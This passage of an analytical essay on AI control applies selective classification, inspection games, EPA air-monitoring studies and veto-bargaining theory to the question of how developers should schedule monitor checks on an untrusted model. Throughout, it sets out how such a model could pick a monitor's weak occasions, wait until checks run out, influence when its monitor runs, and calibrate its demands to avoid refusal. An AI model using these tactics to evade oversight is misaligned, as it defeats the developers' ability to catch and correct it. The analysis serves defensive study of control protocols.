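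Recent AI models show the same pattern. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) ranked models' attempts at tasks by estimated confidence. Of the most confident tenth, 98% were correct, compared with 28% of the least confident tenth. The least confident fifth contained half of all the errors. Dropping the least confident tenth raised accuracy in all 36 combinations of model, task and method, by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

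*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a small example of how uneven the gain can be. A model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly, including 47 of the 50 in which a statistical estimate gave the most confidence. It answered only six of the next 25 correctly, compared with nine of the last 25, so the ranking picked out a reliable half but was useless for sorting the rest. A proposer that needs only a few occasions can still use such a ranking, because it doesn't have to order the occasions it won't use.

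However, the quality of the ranking matters a great deal. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two ways of measuring confidence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, one method had a 10% error rate and the other more than 20%. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small language models to judge their own answers and measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. One model scored 89% on a set of difficult science questions, but another scored 36% on questions about common misconceptions, so relying on its confidence would have been worse than choosing at random. A proposer with a ranking this bad would have a negative covariance, and the attacks it chose would pass less often than average.

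These experiments show that models' errors are often predictable enough to make selection worthwhile. They are less direct evidence about attack selection, because they measure a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas an untrusted model must predict the errors of a different model. It may be worse at this, even if it predicts its own errors well.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an imaginary one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share *a* of all questions and answers only a share *c*, perfect ranking gives it an accuracy of:

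- 100%, if *c* is no larger than *a*
- *a* / *c*, if *c* is larger than *a*

The same limit applies to attacks if *a* is the average pass rate and *c* is the share of occasions attacked. A monitor with a 4.5% average pass rate might miss every attack on 45 occasions in 1,000 and catch every attack on the rest. A proposer that could identify those 45 occasions and attacked only then would never be caught. Even with an average detection rate of 99.9%, a proposer that attacks on only one occasion in 1,000 could have a 100% pass rate. The average alone limits a proposer that chooses perfectly only when *c* is greater than *a*. For example, if the proposer attacked on half of all occasions and the average pass rate was 4.5%, its own pass rate could be at most 9%.

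Most of the gap between a real chooser and this limit can come from putting cases in the wrong order, which Rabanser and Papernot call ranking error. They find that rescaling a model's confidence to better match the true probabilities does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the order. By the same reasoning, a proposer needs to know only that an attack is more likely to pass on one occasion than on another, not that the chances are 80% and 3%.

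### Errors that choosing cannot exploit

Only a monitor's predictable misses help a proposer choose when to attack, not those due to chance. Two monitors could each miss 4.54% of attacks on average, one with the 20 weak occasions described above and the other with the same 4.54% chance of a miss on every occasion. In a test with one attack on each of the 1,000 occasions, both would miss about 45. Against a perfect chooser that attacks 20 times, the first would miss about 16 on average and the second about one.

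A list of the 45 or so occasions on which the second monitor failed would not help anyone choose where to attack next, because the die would fall differently. A missed attack therefore does not prove that the monitor was likely to fail on that occasion. Li and colleagues face a similar problem with ordinary models. They can observe whether a prediction was wrong, but they have to estimate the underlying chance of error for that kind of case.

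Chance also limits a proposer on the weak occasions. If it attacks on all 20, it should expect the monitor to catch four attacks, and it cannot know which four. Rabanser and Papernot list this kind of uncertainty among their causes as "Bayes noise", the error that remains even after making the best possible use of the available information.

Whether an error counts as chance depends partly on what the proposer knows about the monitor. A monitor that always gives the same score to the same action isn't random, but a proposer that knows too little about it may still be unable to predict its errors, and then gains nothing by choosing. If the proposer learns more, it may be able to predict some of those errors, and its pass rate can rise without any change to the monitor.

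### Fewer occasions mean fewer attempts

A proposer raises its pass rate by giving up chances to attack. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for models that decline to answer. It compares a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first is more reliable, but out of 100 questions it gives about five correct answers while the second gives 72.

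In the example with 1,000 occasions, a perfect chooser that attacks only on the weak ones can expect 16 successes. If the harm it wants requires 30 successes, it has to attack on about 487 occasions, and the monitor would catch about 457 of those attacks. A deployment would be unlikely to continue after that. Selection is therefore most dangerous where one success does most of the damage, such as deleting a company's only backup. It is less useful for harms that build up through many small acts, such as taking a few pence from each of thousands of payments.

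Being caught even once may also end the proposer's opportunities. If the monitor's errors on different occasions are independent, a single attack on a weak occasion has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all 20 pass is only about 1%. If the developer shuts the agent down after the first attack it catches, a proposer that attacks only on weak occasions would get about four attacks through on average. A proposer that attacks at random would average about 0.05, or one success for every 21 agents that tried.

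Even a small share of occasions can be a large number. If an agent handles ten million occasions and 2% are weak, it has 200,000 weak occasions to choose from. Even a proposer that needs hundreds of successes could then attack only on weak occasions. The need for many attacks protects a developer only if there are few weak occasions or if caught attacks have consequences.

### The optimizer's curse

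Attack selection resembles several other effects that arise when someone picks the best-looking option. One is the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), the source of the term, shows that if a person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be one that errs upwards.

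Suppose the monitor would miss 4.5% of attacks on each of three occasions. The proposer does not know this and estimates each rate with a random error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. Its highest estimate will average about 5.4%, but an attack on that occasion still passes 4.5% of the time, so the proposer gains nothing by choosing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the "curse" is this excessive optimism and does not mean that the choice was bad.

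Attack selection produces a gain because some occasions are weaker than others, but a proposer can benefit from selection and still overestimate its success. If the proposer that picked 40 occasions had classified all of them as weak, it would have predicted that 80% of its attacks would pass. The actual figure of 31.9% is 48 points below that prediction but still 27 points above the average. Overestimating its success might lead such a proposer to attack too often, but a developer can hardly count on that.

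### Goodhart effects and adversarial examples

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Goodhart's law is now often stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of the law, based on earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the extremal form, strong optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated.

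The causal form arises when two things are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but lengthening an answer for its own sake does not improve it. In the adversarial form, an AI system manipulates the measure.

The harm from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, optimising the measure produces only a weak Goodhart effect. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores can coincide with worse results on the goal.

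Attack selection does not require any such breakdown. In the 1,000-occasion example, the monitor's pass chance on each occasion, *m*(*x*), is the same as in the test, and only the proposer's choices, *s*(*x*), change. Goodhart's law becomes relevant if a developer rewards engineers for raising the average detection rate. They may then improve detection on the 980 ordinary occasions and neglect the 20 weak ones, as in the comparison of improvements above. The average would rise while the proposer's best result stayed at 80%.

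Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. They are a form of disguise, so they raise *m*(*x*) itself. Assigning the same attacks to occasions at random would remove the gain from selection but keep any gain from disguise.

A proposer could use both methods, so a high pass rate alone does not show how well it chooses. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in models trained to decline questions. One such training method produced fewer errors than withholding a standard model's least confident answers when both answered the same share of questions. This advantage came from giving better answers rather than from better choices about when to decline. About 84% of the answers the trained models withheld would have been wrong, compared with about 85% for the best of the simple confidence measures.

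## When does a violator who can wait act, and how should checks be spread?

So far, an attack on each occasion has had a fixed chance of passing. A developer can also vary that chance over time by choosing which actions to examine closely. If it can make only a few close checks, and the untrusted model can tell when they have run out, the model can behave well until then.

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to verify arms control agreements but could not inspect everything. In the mathematicians' models, called inspection games, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who gains by breaking a rule.

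### Dresher's inspection game

An early version by the mathematician Melvin Dresher gives the inspector a fixed number of checks to use over a larger number of periods. The violator wants to break the rule once. In each period, the inspector decides whether to check and the violator decides whether to act, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The violator sees every check and can count how many remain.

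The violator collects a reward if it acts in a period without a check, but if it acts during a check, it incurs a penalty and play ends. Once the inspector has no checks left, the violator can act safely. If the inspector has enough checks to cover every remaining period, the violator obeys.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the game to a violator that may act several times, with a different reward for each success. In one example, the violator steals nuclear material in a series of thefts, and the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb.

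### Three periods and one check

Suppose there are three periods, one check and one intended violation. Success is worth 1 to the violator, and getting caught is worth −1. We can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last period.

If the inspector still has the check in period 3, the inspector uses it then, and the violator obeys and gets 0. If the inspector has already used the check, the violator acts and gets 1.

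In period 2, with the check still unused, let *p* be the chance that the inspector uses it. The violator can expect:

- from acting now: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- from waiting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A higher *p* makes acting less attractive, but it makes waiting more attractive because the check is more likely to be gone by period 3. The inspector does best by making the two equally attractive, which happens at *p* = 1/3, where the violator expects 1/3 from either.

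In period 1, acting gives the violator an expected payoff of 1 − 2*p*, as before. Waiting gives 1 if the inspector uses the check and 1/3 if it does not, for an expected payoff of *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. Both options give 1/2 when *p* = 1/4.

Seen from the start, the check falls in periods 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An even spread looks more natural, but it does worse against a violator that watches:

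| Inspector's schedule | Violator's best plan | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A period announced in advance | Act in another period | 1 |
| Each period equally likely | Wait until the check has gone | 2/3 |
| Chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | Acting and waiting pay the same | 1/2 |
| Each period equally likely, past checks hidden | Act in any period | 1/3 |

A violator that acts only after the check has been used is never penalized. The even schedule uses the check in one of the first two periods two-thirds of the time, so it often leaves the violator a safe period. Holding the check back until the end makes a safe period less likely.

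The violator's best reply to a well-chosen schedule is also random. It acts in period 1 with probability 1/4 and, if the check is still unused, in period 2 with probability 1/3. If the check is used early, the violator always acts. When both sides play this way, the violator succeeds 62.5% of the time, is caught 12.5% of the time, and never acts the remaining 25% of the time.

### The value formula

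Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods *n* and checks *m*. Let the penalty be *b* times the reward, and write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For one intended violation with a reward of 1, the solution is:

violator's expected gain = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

chance of a check in the first period = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

where *s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0)*b*ᵐ + C(*n*, 1)*b*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *m*)

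With three periods, one check and a penalty of 1, C(2, 1) is 2 and *s*(3, 1) is 1 + 3 = 4, which gives the gain of 1/2 found above. The inspector reapplies the second formula in each later period, using the numbers of periods and checks that remain.

For ten periods and a penalty of 1, the results are:

| Checks | Chance of a check in period 1 | Expected gain | Expected gain if past checks are hidden |
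|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the inspector spreads its checks evenly, which is best when the violator cannot see them. Hiding past checks matters more when the inspector has more checks available. With five checks in ten periods, a violator that cannot see past checks has no reason to act, while one that can count them still expects a gain of 0.20.

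If the violator intends several violations, the numerator of the first fraction becomes *r*₁C(*n* − 1, *m*) + *r*₂C(*n* − 2, *m*) + …, where *r*₁ is the reward for the first success, *r*₂ the reward for the second, and so on. In the three-period game, a violator that wants to act twice, for a reward of 1 each time, has an expected payoff of 3/4. If only the second success earns a reward, as when a thief needs two batches of material to build a bomb, the expected payoff is 1/4.

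Von Stengel proves that the inspector's schedule does not depend on how many violations the violator intends or how many have already succeeded, as long as the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. The inspector therefore does not need to know what happened in the periods it did not check, which is information it rarely has.

### An inspector who commits to the schedule

In the game above, the violator's gain equals the inspector's loss. In practice, an inspector usually dislikes even a caught violation, because the rule has failed to prevent it. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 from a caught violation and 1 from an undetected one. With three periods and one check, von Stengel's formulas give an expected loss of 0.8.

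The game theorist Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by committing to its random schedule in advance, which is called inspector leadership. For example, it could use a roulette wheel, whose odds the violator can verify, to decide whether to check in each period. The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but the violator now obeys for as long as a check remains. The inspector's expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the violator's expected payoff stays at 0.5.

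The violator obeys at these odds because acting and waiting are worth the same to it, and the inspector could make waiting the better choice by checking very slightly more often. The inspector has to commit to these odds because, if the violator is going to obey anyway, the inspector would rather save its check for later. A violator that expected this would act.

The violator behaves lawfully until the checks run out. In the three-period example, the wheel puts the check in one of the first two periods half the time, and the violator acts after it without risk. The inspector never catches anyone under this arrangement, so a clean record while checks remain does not show that the violator is harmless.

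Heavier penalties do not fully solve this problem. If the penalty is 9 times the reward, the violator still expects to gain 1/6 of the reward. The inspector saves the check for the last period five times out of six, but otherwise uses it early, which leaves the violator a safe period afterward.

### A fixed quota or a fixed rate

The safe period exists because the inspector has a quota. The inspector can instead check each period with the same probability, regardless of earlier checks. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension of his model in which a public randomising device sets an overall inspection frequency of this kind.

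In the three-period example, a rate of 1/3 also gives one check on average. The violator then expects a payoff of 1/3 whenever it acts, compared with 1/2 under the best quota, and counting past checks doesn't help it. If the penalty is 9 times the reward, a rate of 10% is enough to remove the gain, so a rate of 1/3 is more than enough.

The disadvantage is that the inspector's workload varies. With a rate of 1/3 over three periods, there is a 26% chance that the inspector must make two or three checks. This is a serious problem for an agency with one inspection team, but it matters much less at the scale of an AI deployment. A developer that checks each of 10,000 actions with a probability of 2% will make 200 checks on average, and between 170 and 230 about 95% of the time. A modest reserve of reviewers would therefore prevent a point at which the model could count on there being no more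 checks.

### Checks that can miss

Dresher and von Stengel assume that a check always catches a violation in progress. If it does so only 80% of the time, the violator's expected gain in the three-period game with one check and a penalty of 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.56. At 20%, the gain is 0.87, and the violator will act even when it knows a check is coming.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, analyse a single-period game with imperfect checks. Let *l* be the violator's profit if it gets away, *f* the fine if it does not, *λ* the chance that a check catches a violation, and *q* the chance of a check. The violator's expected gain from breaking the rule is:

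(1 − *λq*)*l* − *λqf*

It breaks even when *q* = *l* / (*λ*(*l* + *f*)), and any higher rate of checking deters it. If the fine is 9 times the profit, the required rates are:

| Chance that a check catches a violation | Rate of checking needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

If a check catches less than 10% of violations, even checking everything will not deter the violator. An inspector with such poor checks should improve them before running more.

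The formula also shows how to divide checks between strong and weak occasions. In the earlier example of 980 ordinary occasions and 20 weak ones, suppose reviewers would catch 97% of attacks on the ordinary occasions and 20% on the weak ones. With the same fine, they need to check 10.3% of the ordinary occasions and 50% of the weak ones, or about 111 in total. If they do not know which occasions are weak, they have to check half of all occasions, or 500. Identifying the weak occasions therefore greatly reduces the number of checks needed, even if nobody can make the checks more accurate.

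These figures assume that the inspector commits to a rate of checking. Without that commitment, a heavier fine may do little to reduce violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. A larger penalty lets the authorities deter violators with fewer checks, so they check less until violating is as attractive as before. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version, a larger fine does reduce violations, but only because the inspector collects the money and so has more reason to check.

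### When getting caught is not the end

Dresher's game stops when the inspector catches the violator. Von Stengel thinks this suits arms control and other settings where a known violator faces much tighter surveillance. Earlier models by Kuhn, Sakaguchi, and Ferguson and Melolidakis let play continue.

The assumption that a catch ends the game makes a noticeable difference. Suppose that a caught violator in the three-period game pays the penalty of 1 but can try again in the next period. Getting caught in period 1 or 2 now has a benefit, because it uses up the only check. The violator's expected gain rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as if a catch ended the game but carried no penalty. This version of the game is closer to the situation of a developer that blocks one harmful action and lets the same agent continue.

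### One inspector, several violators

An inspector watching several parties also has to decide whether to examine all of them briefly or a few thoroughly. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for two parties, in which the best choice depends on how detection improves with effort. If the first hours of work improve detection the most, the inspector should divide its time between both parties. If a short look reveals little and detection improves faster with more time, it should pick one party at random and examine it thoroughly.

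Suppose reviewers have ten hours for two agents, and ten hours on one agent would catch 60% of its violations. If five hours would catch 40%, they should spend five on each, because spending all ten on an agent chosen at random would give each violation only a 30% chance of being caught. If five hours would catch just 10%, choosing one agent at random is better.

The random choice must stay secret until the work starts. An agent that learns the reviewers have chosen the other agent faces no risk, like the violator that knows the check is gone.

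### Air monitors that run every sixth day

American air quality regulation shows what happens when inspectors announce their schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face expensive requirements. Many compliance monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. To save money, the EPA lets some sites take readings only every third or sixth day, and for decades it published the calendar in advance.

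In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images, which covered both monitored and unmonitored days, to measure particles near 1,193 of the monitoring sites that ran every sixth day from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

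Zou did not run a randomised trial, but the calendar comes close to one. A six-day cycle moves through every day of the week, so weekends and ordinary working patterns should average out. Several comparisons also point to the monitors as the cause:

- There was no gap at sites that took readings every day.
- There was no gap at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit.
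- At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have taken readings and hardly changed on other days. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days, rather than moving their dirtiest work to unmonitored ones. In terms of attack selection, they violated by default and held back only when they were monitored.

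The average gap was small, given that the schedule was public a year ahead. But the gap was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and undetectable when pollution had been far below it. Polluters responded mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences.

Industries also differed in how easily they could respond. Coal power plants often run around the clock and cannot cheaply change their output for one day. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and so have room to shift production.

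Local governments seem to have taken part. They issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found them 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. This is a strong sign of strategic timing, but it explains only a small part of the overall pattern, since it accounts for only about 100 warnings.

More frequent checks appeared to help. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found some response at sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates are an alternative, but technicians and laboratories need notice. Zou notes that if the EPA drew the dates at the start of the year and sent them to local governments, they might still reach local polluters.

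### Monitors that stop when pollution is expected

In September 2013, officials closed two lanes to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. The EPA blamed an equipment fault.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) asked whether that monitor also tended to stop at other convenient times. State and local governments run the monitors, and the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to a quarter of its readings. The same governments forecast pollution and issue public alerts, so they often know when a high reading is coming.

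The Jersey City monitor normally produced readings on 88% of days. For 21 alerts from 2007 to 2014, that rate was about 29 percentage points lower on the day of the alert and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and compared the average rate in the week around each alert. Only 1.4% of the random versions produced a difference as large as the real one.

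They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7%, or about 159, as having unusual patterns. They would expect to flag about 68 by chance alone, so chance may explain many of the flags. But the flagged monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas and were more common in counties that already exceeded a legal limit. On average, the monitors they did not flag showed no drop around alerts.

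EPA officials told the researchers that agencies may have a harmless reason for taking monitors offline, which is maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The data cannot rule this out for a particular monitor. Whatever the motive, the missing days make the air look cleaner than it was.

In these cases, the violator can create an unchecked period instead of waiting for one. An untrusted model could do the same if it could influence when its monitor runs. A developer can reduce the incentive to do so by examining unchecked actions later, or by not letting the agent work while the monitor is down.

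### The Inspector General's report

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) compares pollution at 1,187 monitoring sites on days when they were on and days when they were off, from 2014 to 2020. Sites meant to run every third day had about 9% more pollution on days when they were off, and sites meant to run daily had about 4% more. The result for sites meant to run every sixth day was inconclusive.

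These findings fit the idea of strategic timing but conflict with Zou's on where it happens. He found a gap only at the sixth-day sites. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods. Zou used lightly processed satellite readings and checked that his result held after controlling for weather and season. The auditors' main comparison had no such controls and did not exclude wildfires. They also used pollution estimates from a model that combines satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so a missing reading might affect the estimate. Zou's study is the stronger evidence that a published calendar causes the gap.

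The auditors also tested sites one by one. Of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off and 17 when they were on. For the 609 daily sites, the numbers were 22 and 24, which suggests no general pattern and weakens the 4% figure. The auditors stress that their results do not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the auditors.

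One case in the report resembles that of a violator that watches each check as it happens. Texas gave a company air monitoring data at five-minute intervals, and a news organisation reported that the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions and keep the nearby monitor's readings low. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

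In December 2024, the EPA stopped posting its calendar and now gives it only to those who need it. This should make it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but state and local agencies still receive the dates, and Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that some of them use the dates strategically. As long as sites keep to a regular cycle, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest, so secrecy protects a regular schedule much less than a random one.

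These studies give good evidence that violators exploit predictable schedules. They do not measure how much a random schedule would improve behaviour, because none of them randomly assigned some places a predictable schedule and others an unpredictable one.

### From polluters to AI models

The 1.6% gap in Zou's study is a poor guide to how much an untrusted model would change its behaviour between checked and unchecked occasions. That figure averages thousands of businesses and drivers, most of whom had no reason to look at the calendar or could not easily change their plans. A model that behaves well during a check gives up only that one opportunity to misbehave, and it needs no spare production capacity. The larger gaps near the legal limit, where the incentive was strongest, are more relevant.

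Random checks are also easier to arrange for a model than for a smokestack, because software can choose an action at random just before it takes effect and a reviewer does not have to drive to a monitoring site. The practical objections that led the EPA to use a regular calendar therefore mostly do not apply here. A developer can also choose checks by suspicion score, which raises separate questions about what the model can predict.

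Memory could make a model either weaker or stronger than a human violator. A model that starts each session with no record of earlier ones cannot count checks across sessions, so past checks are easy to hide from it. But an agent that can read its own logs or exchange notes with other agents may remember more than any person. How much an agent can learn about past checks also depends on whether they leave a trace, since it can tell when an action is blocked but may not find out about a later review.

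The greatest uncertainty is what a model would count as a penalty. A factory owner fears fines, but nobody knows how a harmful model would weigh shutdown or retraining against a successful attack. If it expects the developer to replace it next week anyway, the penalty may be close to zero. The formula then gives an expected gain of (*n* − *m*)/*n*, the share of periods without a check. Checks can still catch such a model but cannot deter it, and it no longer gains from watching past checks.

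A developer that does not know the penalty cannot find the best quota schedule, but a wrong guess raises the violator's expected gain only moderately. In the three-period example, an even schedule gives a violator with a penalty of 1 an expected gain of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The schedule designed for that penalty gives a violator with no penalty 3/4 instead of 2/3. With a fixed rate of checking, the developer does not have to choose between the two schedules.

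Deterrence is least likely to work for the attacks that matter most. If the model gains 9 times as much from one success as it loses from the penalty, deterrence requires a 90% chance of catching each attempt under Kolokoltsov and colleagues' formula, which occasional checks cannot provide. The developer has to check almost every action that could do irreversible damage, and save random checks for actions where a single success is worth less to the model.

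Inspector leadership also depends on the model knowing the inspection rule and believing it. A developer can tell the model that it will check a given share of actions at random, and then keep to that rate even when work is urgent. If the model has learned from experience that checks become rarer before deadlines, the announced rate will not deter it at those times.

In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model of a large population, people copy whatever has worked for others, so violations spread when the risk of getting caught is too low and die out when it is high enough. Copies of an AI model do not need to learn from each other this way, because they start with the same tendencies. If one would attack on a certain kind of occasion, the others probably would too.

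This helps the developer if it treats one catch as evidence about every copy. Suppose ten copies each attack once, and the developer checks 10% of their actions and never misses an attack it checks. It has a 65% chance of catching at least one attack, and it can then stop every copy. But if all ten attack at once, about nine attacks will already have succeeded. Stopping every copy after the first catch limits the damage only if the attacks are spread over time, or if the developer can delay actions until it has finished the checks.

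## What if the proposer does not know what will be refused?

The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows exactly how much the veto-holder will accept. An untrusted model usually has to guess, because it may not know the monitor's threshold or what score its action will get. Political economists study this as veto bargaining with incomplete information, in which the proposer knows only the odds that a demand will pass.

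### One demand with an unknown limit

Suppose the highest demand a veto-holder will accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The proposer can make one demand, and a refusal leaves it with nothing. If it knows the limit, it asks for exactly that amount and gets 50 on average. If it does not, a demand of *x* passes with probability 1 − *x*/100, so its expected gain is:

*x*(1 − *x*/100)

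The best demand is 50, which passes half the time and brings in 25 on average. Not knowing the limit therefore halves the proposer's gain.

Now suppose a refusal also costs the proposer a penalty *c*, perhaps because the developer retrains the model. The expected gain becomes *x*(1 − *x*/100) − *cx*/100, and the best demand falls to (100 − *c*)/2:

| Penalty | Best demand | Chance it passes | Average amount that passes | Net gain |
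|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |
| 80 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | None | – | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 40 reduces the proposer's net gain by 64%, but it reduces the average amount that passes by only 16%, from 25 to 21. If the demands are attacks, the second figure matters more to the developer because it measures the harm done.

The proposer can still gain from a small demand. If the penalty for refusal is 40, a demand of 5 succeeds 95% of the time and gains the proposer 2.75 on average. Each extra unit demanded raises the chance of refusal by one percentage point, so the first unit adds about 1 to the expected gain and subtracts about 1% of the penalty. With these odds, only a higher penalty removes the gain, and at a penalty of 100 no demand has a positive expected gain.

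The result is different if the proposer knows that the limit is between 40 and 60. Its best demand is then 40, compared with an average of 50 if it knew the limit exactly. But no penalty can deter a demand of 40, because the veto-holder always accepts it. Penalties work only if even modest demands might be refused.

Random inspections can add that risk. In the original example with a penalty of 40, suppose inspections block one demand in ten, regardless of size. A demand of 5 then loses about 1.5 on average, but a demand of 30 still gains 4.1. Inspections would have to block just over 18% of demands to eliminate that gain.

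An untrusted model's demand is the amount of harm it attempts, so the comparison holds only if the monitor tends to give more harmful actions higher suspicion scores.

### Why a proposer may offer a menu

Kartik and colleagues study a proposer who can offer several options at once, as a search committee does when it puts forward three candidates. Only the veto-holder knows her ideal option. She picks the offered option closest to it, or keeps the fallback if that is closer.

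Suppose a proposer that wants as much as possible would have asked for 40. It does better by letting the veto-holder choose any amount from 40 upwards. Any veto-holder who would have accepted 40 still accepts at least that much, and one whose ideal is 45 now chooses 45.

Adding options below 40 is riskier for the proposer. They reduce refusals, but a veto-holder whose ideal is 25 would have accepted 40 and can now choose 25. Whether to add them depends on which ideals are common. Suppose a menu includes 20 and 40 but nothing in between. A veto-holder whose ideal is 25 picks 20, and one whose ideal is 35 picks 40. Compared with a menu that fills the gap, this one gets the proposer 5 less in the first case and 5 more in the second, so the proposer should fill the gap if lower ideals are more common.

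Kartik and colleagues show that if lower ideals are more common throughout the range, the proposer should let the veto-holder choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. If higher ideals are more common and the proposer does not mind risk, it should offer only its own ideal. A proposer that dislikes risk offers a wider choice, because a veto would leave it with nothing.

In the example with a limit from 0 to 100, the veto-holder's ideal is half her limit, so it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. A single demand of 50 gets the proposer 25 on average. If the proposer instead lets her choose any amount from a menu, she chooses her ideal, which also averages 25. The proposer does equally well either way, but the veto-holder does much better with the menu. If her ideal is 20, she would refuse a demand of 50 and get 0, and if her ideal is 30, she would accept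 50. The menu gives her exactly her ideal in both cases.

Both sides can also gain. Under fairly general conditions, Kartik and colleagues prove that the proposer's best menu of the form "this much or more" makes it better off than its best single offer and leaves no veto-holder worse off. The proposer is more willing to compromise with a menu because lowering the minimum doesn't reduce what it gets from those who would choose more anyway, whereas lowering a single demand reduces what it gets from everyone who would have accepted the higher figure.

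A menu does not always help the veto-holder. The more a proposer expects her to agree, the less reason it has to offer small options, so she gets less choice. By the same logic, a monitor with a reputation for leniency may attract larger demands.

Kartik and colleagues give an example from 2007, when Congress passed a bill to fund the Iraq war that set a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing American troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress did not have the votes to override him. The version that became law replaced the deadline with vague metrics that gave him more discretion. This fits the theory, but legislatures also give presidents discretion to use the executive's expertise, and it is hard to separate that motive from the desire to avoid a veto.

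The veto-holder can also require the proposer to offer several options. In American criminal trials, a jury can often convict a defendant of a less serious crime than the one charged, so the prosecutor cannot force it to choose between the most serious charge and an acquittal. Similarly, if an agent asks for access to the whole customer database, a developer could require it to also offer narrower options, such as read-only access to one month's invoices.

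A longer menu of options helps only if the monitor can tell them apart. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies veto bargaining in which some proposals may not be viable and the responder may be unable to evaluate them. If an untrusted model hides the same harmful step in every option, a longer menu offers no protection.

### When the proposer supplies the evidence

A veto-holder may not know what she wants until she learns more. For example, a manager might not know how much access the invoicing work requires and might ask the agent to find out. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) analyses a proposer that can design a study of the veto-holder's ideal outcome. The proposer can choose what the study measures but cannot falsify the result.

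In their main model, the veto-holder's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from her ideal, so she accepts any demand up to twice her expected ideal. Suppose the proposer wants 100 and its dissatisfaction grows in the same way. Suppose also that the veto-holder's ideal is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100, where a negative ideal means that she would prefer a change in the opposite direction, such as less access than the agent has now. Her expected ideal is 0, so without more information she accepts nothing.

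The proposer's best study tells the vetoer only whether her ideal is above −33. This is true two-thirds of the time, and her expected ideal then rises to 33, so she accepts a demand of 67. If she had known her ideal exactly, the proposer would still have asked for 67, but she would have accepted only a third of the time. The study therefore doubles the proposer's chance of success without making any false statements.

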